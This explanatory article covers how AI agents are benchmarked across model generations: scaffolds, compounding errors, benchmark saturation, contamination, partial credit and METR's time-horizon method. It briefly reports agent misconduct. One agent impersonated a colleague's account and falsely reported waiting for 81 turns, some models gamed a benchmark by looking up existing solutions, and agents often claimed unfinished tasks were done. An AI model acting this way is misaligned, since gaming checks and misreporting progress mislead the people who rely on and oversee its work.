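# Measuring progress in AI agents across model generations, and why earlier frontier systems look weak in retrospect

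## What is compared when AI agents of different generations are tested?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Software runs the model in a loop, so that it can act, see the result and act again. Agents repair software, fill in web forms and analyse data. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replace their leading models several times a year, and each replacement begins a new model generation. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time.

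Researchers compare generations of AI agents by giving them sets of tasks and counting how many they finish. The counts have risen fast, and agents that impressed people in 2024 or 2025 now look clumsy. It is hard to tell from the counts whether those agents really were clumsy, because a test of an agent measures more than the model inside it.

### One bug, followed through the loop

A user of scikit-rf, a Python package for radio engineering, reported a bug in one of its plotting functions. The code was supposed to catch values that would cause a division by zero, but it checked the variable x instead of y. *SWE-rebench* (2025), a benchmark built from real reports of this kind, includes a lightly shortened record of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model working on the bug.

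The model first received a long text containing the bug report, a list of available commands, a limit of one command per reply and a ban on changing existing tests. It replied with a line or two of reasoning and a command to search for the function's name. Back came the location, line 4830 of a file with 8,517 lines. The model's next reply opened the file at that point, and the one after replaced the two faulty lines. It then needed three directory listings to find the project's tests, ran them, saw no new errors and submitted the change. (The instructions also advised writing a script to reproduce the fault. GPT-4.1 skipped that and argued from the code.)

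Nothing went wrong in that run, so it doesn't show the model retrying, but the instructions include a toy example that does. A buggy program meant to print the first ten prime numbers prints a list that includes 4, 6, 8 and 9. The model receives that output, extends a loop by one, runs the program again and gets the right list.

In both cases the model contributed only text. The scaffold supplied the instructions and commands, carried out each command, and returned the output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same division of labour in OpenAI's coding agent. Each response from the model is either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it is a request, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the output to the text so far, and queries the model again. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the scaffold replaces the history with a condensed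 version when it passes a certain length. The information available to the model after that depends partly on how well the history was condensed.

Many authors call the scaffold a "harness". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for the part that makes the agent run and "scaffolding" for the instructions, tools and format the model works from. Here, "scaffold" covers both, since a test score depends on both.

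Some models perform poorly even in a good scaffold. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which does well on ordinary code-writing tests, ran in the same scaffold as GPT-4.1. It kept sending several commands where the rules allowed only one, and it made up the computer's replies instead of waiting for them.

### Why many steps are harder than one answer

An agent has more chances to go wrong than a model that answers a single question. The scikit-rf repair took about eight commands, and bigger jobs take hundreds. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and no mistake can be undone, the chance of completing t steps is p^t. An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and raising the per-step rate to 99.9% would increase that to about 90%.

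| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 10 steps | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

The last column comes from solving p^t = s for t, which gives t = ln(s)/ln(p), with s set at one half. On a test of single questions, a move from 99% to 99.9% is less than one point and looks like stagnation, but it makes the task that an agent can finish half the time ten times as long. A new model generation can therefore be a small step on short questions and a large one on long jobs, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, and both measurements can be correct.

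Real agents lose accuracy over several steps, though compounding errors are seldom the only reason. In *Less Is More* (2026), a tool-using agent built on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model got 25% of its results right, compared with 58.3% for another method using the same model. The agent averaged 4.8 steps per attempt. If each step were 90% reliable, compounding would cut success to about 60%, which could account for much of the gap. But the experiment did not isolate the effect of compounding, and some runs failed because the agent kept calling tools without settling on an answer.

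Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant reliability directly. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns also dropped, so its reliability was not constant.

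Earlier mistakes caused part of the drop. When the record of earlier turns contained planted errors, the models made more errors later, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that write out their reasoning before answering largely avoided the problem. The strongest of these at the time, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn, compared with 432 for the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet.

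The other assumption, that no mistake can be undone, fits agents even less well, since an agent can rerun the program after an edit, find its mistakes and undo them. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) studied an early coding agent built on GPT-4 Turbo. In just over half of the agent's runs, an automatic syntax check rejected at least one edit. An attempt at an edit still had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2% after one failure, perhaps partly because hard edits fail repeatedly.

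More recent agents also correct many of their own errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks and identified 1,403 errors. The agents corrected 725 of them without outside help, often within a few steps. In 172 of those cases, ordinary progress on the task removed the error, with no recorded sign that the agent had recognised it. The agents corrected a smaller share of errors on web tasks (66 of 201).

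In a rough calculation, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right and repairs half of its errors performs like one that gets 99.5% right. It finishes a 100-step task about 61% of the time, compared with 37% if it repaired no errors. A test of single answers would miss this gain because the individual steps are no more accurate.

Some errors stay put, however. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error typically entered less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs the record contained evidence against it before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on the evidence. (These are all failures, so the figures give no general rate of repair.)

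In one run at a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

*The Horizon Gap*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". That seems right given one of its examples, a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models ran the business at a profit most of the time, but some runs collapsed into a loop and rarely recovered. The formula predicts a smooth decline in success as tasks get longer, which doesn't account for this split between profitable and collapsed runs.

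### What a score contains

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, uses bugs reported in public Python projects as its tasks. A fix counts if the tests that used to fail now pass and the other tests still pass. The success rate is the share of tasks that an agent completes.

An agent's results vary between attempts, so the number of attempts matters too. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. It has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row and a more than 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Either figure is a fair description of the agent. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them, and a better model will then barely raise the score.

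Even a simple success rate measures a model and its scaffold together. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo on 300 SWE-bench tasks. It solved 11% with a bare command line and 18% with a scaffold designed to suit language models. Scaffolds still made a difference with better models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite results for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. The model scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. They argue that on long tasks, among frontier models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model.

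*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), by contrast, ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks and found that the choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in success. But the choice of model explained only 2.7%, so the test compared similar models in scaffolds that all worked. The result rules out a large scaffold effect under those conditions, but does not show how a poor or badly matched scaffold would affect success.

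The effect of the scaffold also depends on the type of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agree across scaffolds. The agreement was 0.85 on a benchmark about reproducing scientific results and 0.15 on one about using websites. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), switching scaffold had no consistent effect across models, so no fixed correction can convert scores from one scaffold to another.

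The comparison also depends on the budget. Yang and colleagues allowed $4 per task and submitted whatever edits existed when the money ran out. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the Kimi K3 model used 1.3 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. The choice of scaffold could easily decide the result under a tight budget, even if it makes no difference under a generous one.

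The date matters because test tasks can end up in the training data of later models, a problem known as contamination. *SWE-rebench* therefore used only faults reported in 2025 for its leaderboard. Benchmark makers also correct tasks and scoring rules after publication, sometimes without changing the benchmark's name.

One remedy is to test every model with the same scaffold. SWE-bench has a separate leaderboard on which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop with a command line and no other tools. This makes models easier to compare, but it favours those that do well with only a command line.

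### Four reasons an old system can look weak

When a former leader looks poor today, any of four causes may be at work, and one low number can mix them.

An earlier system may simply have been weak. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists results for two models from the same company, both run with the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of the tasks, and the later Opus 4.5 solved 76.8%.

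The test itself can also change between measurements. Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the scoring rule rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that certain results were impossible to reproduce exactly. After the test was repaired, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Anyone who compared the first score with a newer model's score on the repaired test would have mistaken the effect of the repairs for an improvement in the model.

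Fast growth alone can make an earlier frontier agent look weak, even if it was remarkable when it was released and was measured correctly. An agent's "time horizon" is the length of task it can finish, measured by how long a skilled person would take. If the time horizon of the best agents doubles every year, the leading agent of three years ago could finish tasks only one eighth as long as today's leader can.

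Finally, the observer's standard may have changed. In 2024, Yang and colleagues' agent solved 12.5% of SWE-bench, which they could fairly call far better than the previous best of 3.8%. A reader in late 2026, used to agents that solve most such tasks, sees a system that failed seven times out of eight. The score is the same, but the reader is comparing it with later agents' scores, a habit known as the shifting-baseline effect.

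## How are multi-step tasks turned into benchmarks, and how long do benchmarks last?

To turn a job into a benchmark task, researchers need a computer environment that starts in the same state every time, instructions for the agent, and an automatic check of whether the agent succeeded. Many also have people attempt the tasks to get a human reference score. Many of the problems with these tasks come from the check, because a long job can usually be done correctly in more ways than the check's designer anticipated.

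The best-known agent benchmarks check results in different ways. WebArena gives the agent working copies of websites, such as a shop and a discussion forum, and checks what it found or changed there. GAIA consists of questions that take several searches or tools to answer but have answers short enough to compare with a stored one. SWE-bench runs a software project's own tests. OSWorld gives the agent a desktop computer and checks the state the agent leaves it in, and Terminal-Bench does much the same with a command line.

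### A two-line repair and an expense claim

One SWE-bench task comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. According to the bug report, Django's login function queried the database even when it received no username. Django's developers fixed this with two lines of code that stop the function early if the username or password is missing.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how a repair like this becomes a task. The agent gets the bug report and the project as it stood before the fix, but not the tests, which come from the developers' change. Its code has to pass every test, so an agent that finds the right function but misses one case gets zero, the same as an agent that edited nothing.

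In a much longer task from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor to OSWorld, the agent has to file an expense claim. It needs a guide to the company's rules, which is open on the screen, to choose the right account codes in an old claims portal. It must match amounts from receipts and e-tickets in an email inbox with charges on a bank's website. The agent also needs employee details for the form, which it can find only in an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. The documents also contain an inconsistency that the agent can't resolve alone, so it should ask the user, who is simulated by another language model with limited knowledge of the case.

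The researchers host copies of these websites themselves so that nothing changes between tests. The checker compares the final state with a list of checkpoints, 27 per task on average, regardless of the route the agent took. One score records whether the agent completed the whole task, and the other gives partial credit. Ordinary code decides most checkpoints, and a language model judges the rest, such as whether an email suits its context. The checkpoints judged by the model account for 11.5% of the total score.

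Two people also worked through each task from start to finish, and several frontier agents attempted it, so that the researchers could find mistakes and loopholes. In one of their examples, a task asks for the shortest walking route, and a checker that looked only at the stops would accept a driving route.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The launch and human scores below come from the benchmarks' original papers and announcements, except for the Terminal-Bench launch score, which Anthropic published the month the test appeared. Most of the 2026 scores come from a June table in which R&D World (2026) collected figures published by Anthropic and OpenAI.

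| Benchmark | Launch | Best score at launch (history) | Human score | Latest 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | July 2023 | 14% (GPT-4) | 78% | Not in the June table |
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 2% (Claude 2) | None | See SWE-bench Verified |
| GAIA | November 2023 | 15% (GPT-4 with plugins) | 92% | Not in the June table |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | 12% (GPT-4) | 72% | 85.0% on the corrected OSWorld-Verified (Mythos 5, June) |
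| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33% (GPT-4o) | None | 95.5% (Mythos 5, June) |
| Terminal-Bench | May 2025 | 43% (Claude Opus 4) | None | 88.0% on version 2.1 (Mythos 5, June); 60.9% on version 4.0 (Mythos 5.1, September) |

SWE-bench has no human score because a human developer had already solved every task. That doesn't mean another competent developer would pass every test.

In 2024, the best agent completed about one in eight OSWorld tasks, while people completed nearly three quarters. Anthropic's Mythos 5 has since passed the human score, but on the corrected edition of the benchmark, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that the original tasks involved only 1.35 applications on average and that the median task took a person about two minutes, although *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes the 369 original tasks as requiring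 work across applications.

Scores in the Terminal-Bench row are harder to compare because the name covers several sets of tasks. The first version had 80 tasks and the second, released in November 2025, had 89, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. The score fell from 88.0% in June to 60.9% in September, but the September test was harder and the model was newer. The September figure comes from gmagazine, which also reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but with stronger safeguards that sometimes interrupt its work. The gap of about five points between them therefore comes from the safeguards rather than ability.

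### From the floor to the ceiling

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a life cycle that most conventional benchmarks share. At first, nearly all the tasks are too hard, so scores are close to the minimum. Scores then climb quickly until the test is saturated. Researchers write a harder test, and the cycle starts again.

His example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020. Random guessing would score 25%, and GPT-2 managed 32.4%. GPT-3 had the top score at launch, 43.9%, and GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. Later gains were small, with GPT-4o scoring 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 scoring 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

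Scores can follow this path even if the models improve at a steady rate. Suppose that every task has 100 steps, that steps succeed independently, and that each model generation halves the error rate per step. If the first generation gets 4% of steps wrong, it finishes about 2% of the tasks. The next five generations finish 13%, 37%, 61%, 78% and 88%. The score rises by 24 points per generation in the middle of the sequence but by only 10 at the end, which would look like a breakthrough followed by a slowdown to someone who watched only the score.

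Real benchmarks mix short and long tasks, which should make scores rise more gradually, but the rise can still be very fast. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which tests agents on scientific research, gmagazine lists 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 24.7% for Fable 5 and 52.6% for Fable 5.1. By November 2026 the best score was 74.6%, from Mythos 5.2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The Terminal-Bench team had announced in March that the test was in development.

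Recent agent benchmarks seem to stop being useful sooner than earlier benchmarks did. MMLU separated the leading models for roughly four years, while OpenAI reported SWE-bench Verified scores for 18 months. These are only a few cases, and there is no exact date when a benchmark stops being useful.

### How SWE-bench Verified stopped working

The original SWE-bench contained vague bug reports and tests that rejected correct fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its tasks. Three engineers checked each task, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Most major developers then reported their scores on this subset.

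By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of these tasks, the tests required details that the bug report never mentioned. For example, the tests for one task, involving the Python code checker pylint, import a function called "get_annotation", which the task description doesn't name. An agent could fix the problem correctly but give its function a different name, and fail before the tests ran. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered extra features. One of these came from a change to the mathematics package SymPy that fixed three bugs at once, and the agent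 had to pass tests for all three after receiving a description of only one.

The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks in the same way. An agent that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, but Mythos 5 scored 95.5% in June 2026. If it took the same 500 tasks with the same tests, it failed only 22 or 23 and must have passed at least 59 of the faulty ones. OpenAI called those tasks extremely difficult or impossible, so some may have been only difficult. To pass the rest, a model would have to guess or already know what the hidden tests required.

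OpenAI found evidence that some of the benchmark's material was already in models' training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. This contamination matters most on faulty tasks, where knowledge of the original fix supplies what the instructions leave out.

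To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models over up to 15 turns per task. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and fix from its ID number alone. GPT-5.2 received the ID number of the Django login task and part of its description, and wrote the two missing lines.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix, but the model placed the lines too early in the function. There they would have blocked some valid logins in which a program identifies the user by something other than a username, such as an email address. The model had clearly seen the fix, but its version might not have passed the tests.

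The questioning showed that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how many points this added to their scores. It is therefore not enough on its own to support OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in real software work. The faulty tests are stronger evidence for that conclusion, at least near the top of the scale, where they could easily account for a few points. They explain much less of the climb from 33% to 80%.

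On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes an attempt to prevent contamination by using public projects whose licences might discourage AI companies from training on the code, and by adding private code from start-ups. Top models scored about 23% on the public tasks when they were scoring over 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

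The best score on the new test then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited that test too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Human engineers, five to a task, counted 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to July 8.

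Some of the broken tasks reject correct work, which lowers scores. Others have tests so incomplete that an unfinished fix can pass, which raises them. Adding or subtracting 30% therefore won't correct an old score.

### Cheating and exhausted tasks

Agents can also get a high score by exploiting the scoring rule without doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. More capable agents have more ways to do it. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* includes a benchmark that asks agents to write missing tests for real software projects. In July 2026 Scale Labs had to change the tasks because frontier models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started to look up the existing solutions online, in the project's history, and sometimes in the source files of installed packages. A developer might reasonably do the same at work, but it meant that a high score on this benchmark no longer showed whether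 the agent could write the tests itself.

Cutting off the internet would prevent some of this, but it would also take away a tool that agents normally use. The Terminal-Bench team left the internet on in version 3.0 and told agents not to look for solutions to the specific tasks. It reports that this was "surprisingly effective". The team also copies the agent's finished files to a separate environment for checking, where the agent can't interfere.

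Even if a benchmark is sound and agents don't cheat on it, it eventually becomes too easy to show how much models differ. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, six recent models scored between 74.6% and 83.8%. On version 3.0, which is harder, the same six scored between 14.3% and 33.8%, and the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points to 12.7.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 is an attempt to make replacement gradual. It removed eight of the 74 tasks and fixed 19. Two of the eight were removed because they were saturated, meaning that every model in the latest generation, including the small ones, solved each task five times out of five. Two others had public solutions.

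Users can now see from the version number what to do with old results. If the first digit changes, the agents have to take the test again. If the second changes, the team can regrade the saved work with the new checker, and if the third changes, the scores stay the same. Version 4.0 also gave agents a flat limit of eight hours per task, so its scores aren't comparable with those from 3.0. The difference between Fable 5's 33.8% on version 3.0 and Fable 5.1's 55.8% on version 4.0 reflects fewer tasks, repaired tests and different time limits as well as a better model.

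### Giving credit for unfinished work

Several 2026 benchmarks use much longer tasks and give partial credit. *OSWorld 2.0*, released in June, has 108 tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as in the original. The paper argues that pass-or-fail scoring is too coarse for tasks this long, because an agent that does most of a job but misses a final check scores the same as one that achieves nothing.

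When the benchmark launched, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available credit. It averaged about 43% of the credit on the tasks it failed to finish. The researchers found that agents forgot stated constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, and guessed when they should have asked the user. Claude Opus 4.8 seldom failed at clicking or coding. In the researchers' comparison by task length, no model completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

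In July, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) brought partial credit to command-line work by dividing each task into subtasks with their own checks. The original Terminal-Bench had recorded only whether a task was solved. By October, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) had repaired faults in the first version, extended it from 46 tasks to 77, and tested 15 models.

The researchers built 30 of the new tasks from programs that already worked, such as a simulation of how sound travels through a room. They ran each program with different settings and gave the agent six of the results as examples. The agent had to write a program that behaved the same way, and the checker tested it on three cases the agent had not seen. This method makes new tasks easier to produce, and the hidden cases stop an agent from passing by copying the examples.

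Each run lasted up to three hours, and the checker scored the work from 0 to 1 every 30 minutes and at the end. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of 0.69 and scored at least 0.95 on 37 of the 77 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.67 and scored at least 0.95 on 32. On 24 tasks, no model reached 0.95, and half of those tasks involved finding and repairing errors in a broken analysis.

Li and colleagues' clearest evidence against pass-or-fail scoring comes from the 30 tasks built from working programs. Across all models, the average score was 0.221 with pass-or-fail scoring and 0.653 with partial credit. If every passing attempt also earned full marks with partial credit, the failed attempts averaged about 0.55. The researchers say that a failing score often hides hours of useful progress.

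Checks during each run provide information that a final score can't. The median successful run took 57 minutes, and 42% of successes came after the first hour. With a one-hour limit, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 model would have ranked ninth instead of fourth. In 65 runs, the agent's final score was clearly lower than an earlier one, often because it had damaged its own work in a game or puzzle. Agents' reports of their own progress are also unreliable, since 92% of the claims that a task was finished came from runs that never passed.

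Partial credit also has problems, though. Someone has to decide how much each stage is worth, and a different scale would have given a score other than 0.653. An unfinished job is also worth very little for many purposes; an employee isn't reimbursed for a half-completed expense claim, for example.

Partial credit can also hide differences between models. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 earned almost the same partial credit, 49.5% and 48.9%, but Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 only 13.0%. The two scores measure different things, so the newer benchmarks are right to publish both.

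Chen and colleagues' survey of 1,547 papers supports the view that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer. But developers increasingly reward agents for intermediate steps during training too. Chen and colleagues worry more generally that if the training and the test share a mistaken idea of what counts as progress, agents will improve on the test without getting better at finishing the work.

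It's also unclear how long the new tests will last. GPT-6 Astra reached 0.95 on 24 of the 30 tasks built from working programs and on 13 of the other 47, so the best model was already close to saturating a large part of the newest tasks when they were released. Scores on *OSWorld 2.0* are also rising quickly. Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks in September, about twice the best score in June, according to gmagazine.

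### The old score goes with the old test

When a new benchmark replaces an old one, the older models' good results usually drop out of the comparison. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, higher than the human score on the original OSWorld, and 20.6% on *OSWorld 2.0*. Fable 5 scored 83.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0. The models that scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro were among the best coding agents of 2025 and had scored over 70% on its predecessor.

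Public trackers make the same switch. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the center's dashboard would move to SWE-bench Pro because scores on the older test were approaching the ceiling. This makes sense for comparing current models. But it replaces the scores that made models from 2024 and 2025 look impressive with scores from a test chosen because models from that period, or later ones, still failed it.

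Removing saturated tasks also lowers scores, but by less. An agent that solved 25 of the 74 tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0 would have scored 34%. If the makers' only change had been to remove two tasks that every current model solves, the same agent would have solved 23 of 72, or 32%.

The new scores are still valid. Opus 4.8 failed four in five of the long office tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. A few weeks earlier, it had passed four in five of the two-minute tasks on the old test, which gave little warning of the later result. But the new results alone don't show whether a model could do almost nothing or nearly everything on the test its contemporaries used.

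## How does the time-horizon method score an agent?

The time-horizon method measures an agent's ability in human working time. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. This puts early and current models on a common scale, which is hard to do with benchmark scores because few benchmarks include both tasks that GPT-2 could attempt and tasks that are hard for a current agent, and a score on one benchmark can't be converted into a score on another.

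METR, a non-profit research group, developed the method. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 13 models released between 2019 and 2025, and METR later added newer models to its chart.

### From timed people to a curve

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest 66 take a person between one and 30 seconds. In one of these, the agent sees four file names and picks the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take between one minute and about 30 hours. In a nine-minute task, the agent must find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it must write a script that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples. The remaining seven are research problems in machine learning, each meant to take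 an expert about eight hours.

METR then had people attempt the tasks. For the longer ones, it hired contractors with an average of about five years' relevant experience. The contractors worked in the same computer environment as the agents, METR recorded their screens, and on most tasks they could earn bonuses for success and speed. METR's own staff did the tasks that take seconds. Altogether, METR used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours.

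A task's human completion time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For two attempts, that is the square root of the two times multiplied together, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. The ordinary average would be two and a half hours, because it gives more weight to a very slow person. Failed attempts don't count, although about half of the attempts on the longer tasks failed. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no usable successful attempt and estimated the time themselves.

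The research problems needed a different rule because people had a fixed time to do as well as they could. METR treated each problem as eight hours long and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, usually in the same simple scaffold. Every run counted as a pass or a fail.

Agents succeeded less often on tasks that take people longer. A straight line against the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rates. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a short announcement of the paper with the same title, suggests that this is because agents have difficulty stringing many actions together.

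The last stage is to fit a curve to each agent's results:

success probability = σ(slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task time)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming one half. A base-2 logarithm counts doublings. If the task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is 50%. The fitting program finds the horizon and slope that make the agent's recorded passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that twenty variations on one puzzle don't dominate the result.

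### A worked example

An agent with a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6 has about a 77% chance of completing a 15-minute task, because the task is two doublings shorter than the horizon and σ(0.6 × 2) ≈ 0.77. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the chance is σ(−0.6 × 2), or about 23%. For this agent, each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds of success by about 45%.

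To find the 80% horizon, set the probability to 0.8. The number inside σ then has to be ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by the slope gives 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon is about one fifth of the 50% horizon, or 12 minutes. The slope alone fixes this ratio:

| Slope | 15-minute task | 1-hour task | 4-hour task | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% | 50% | 35% | 2.4 minutes |
| 0.6 | 77% | 50% | 23% | 12 minutes |
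| 1.2 | 92% | 50% | 8% | 27 minutes |

All three agents have a one-hour time horizon, but they would be very different to work with. Halving the slope squares the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, from about five to about 25. When Kwa and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in their 2025 paper, its 50% horizon was 59 minutes and its 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.7.

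### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours. The most common misreading is that the agent can run for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Each task must also be a coherent whole, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

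The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, many of which the agent either always completes or always fails. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning such an agent on a task it can't do will help little. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across METR's data. Agents got the same result on every attempt at a task 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs on the same task were independent and the usual curve were right.

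METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate every job with an eight-hour day, because METR's test tasks come mostly from computing, are self-contained and have clear instructions. Horizons in other fields can be far shorter. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen.

Finally, the people being timed are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same problems in METR's own code. At those ratios, a task timed at two hours could take a maintainer seven to 24 minutes. The agents' results on that code were in line with the contractors' times, but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. An employer who takes "two hours" to mean two hours of an experienced employee's work will therefore expect too much of the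 agent.

### Twelve hours, or somewhere between five and 66

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Lee reports that METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR researcher David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy."

METR calculates confidence intervals for the horizon by resampling. It draws task families, tasks and runs at random from the results, fits the curve again, and repeats this many times to see how much the horizon varies. The horizon varies a lot for strong agents because they fail few tasks in the suite and pass some of the hardest, so there is little data on where their success rate drops below half.

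In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR (2026) reports that the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the confidence intervals for recent models. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. No task in the suite was longer than about 30 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

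With so little evidence from long tasks, failures on easy tasks can raise an agent's 50% horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and refitted the curve, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so when an agent does fail a few, the fitted curve is shallower and takes longer to fall to 50%. Without those failures, the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

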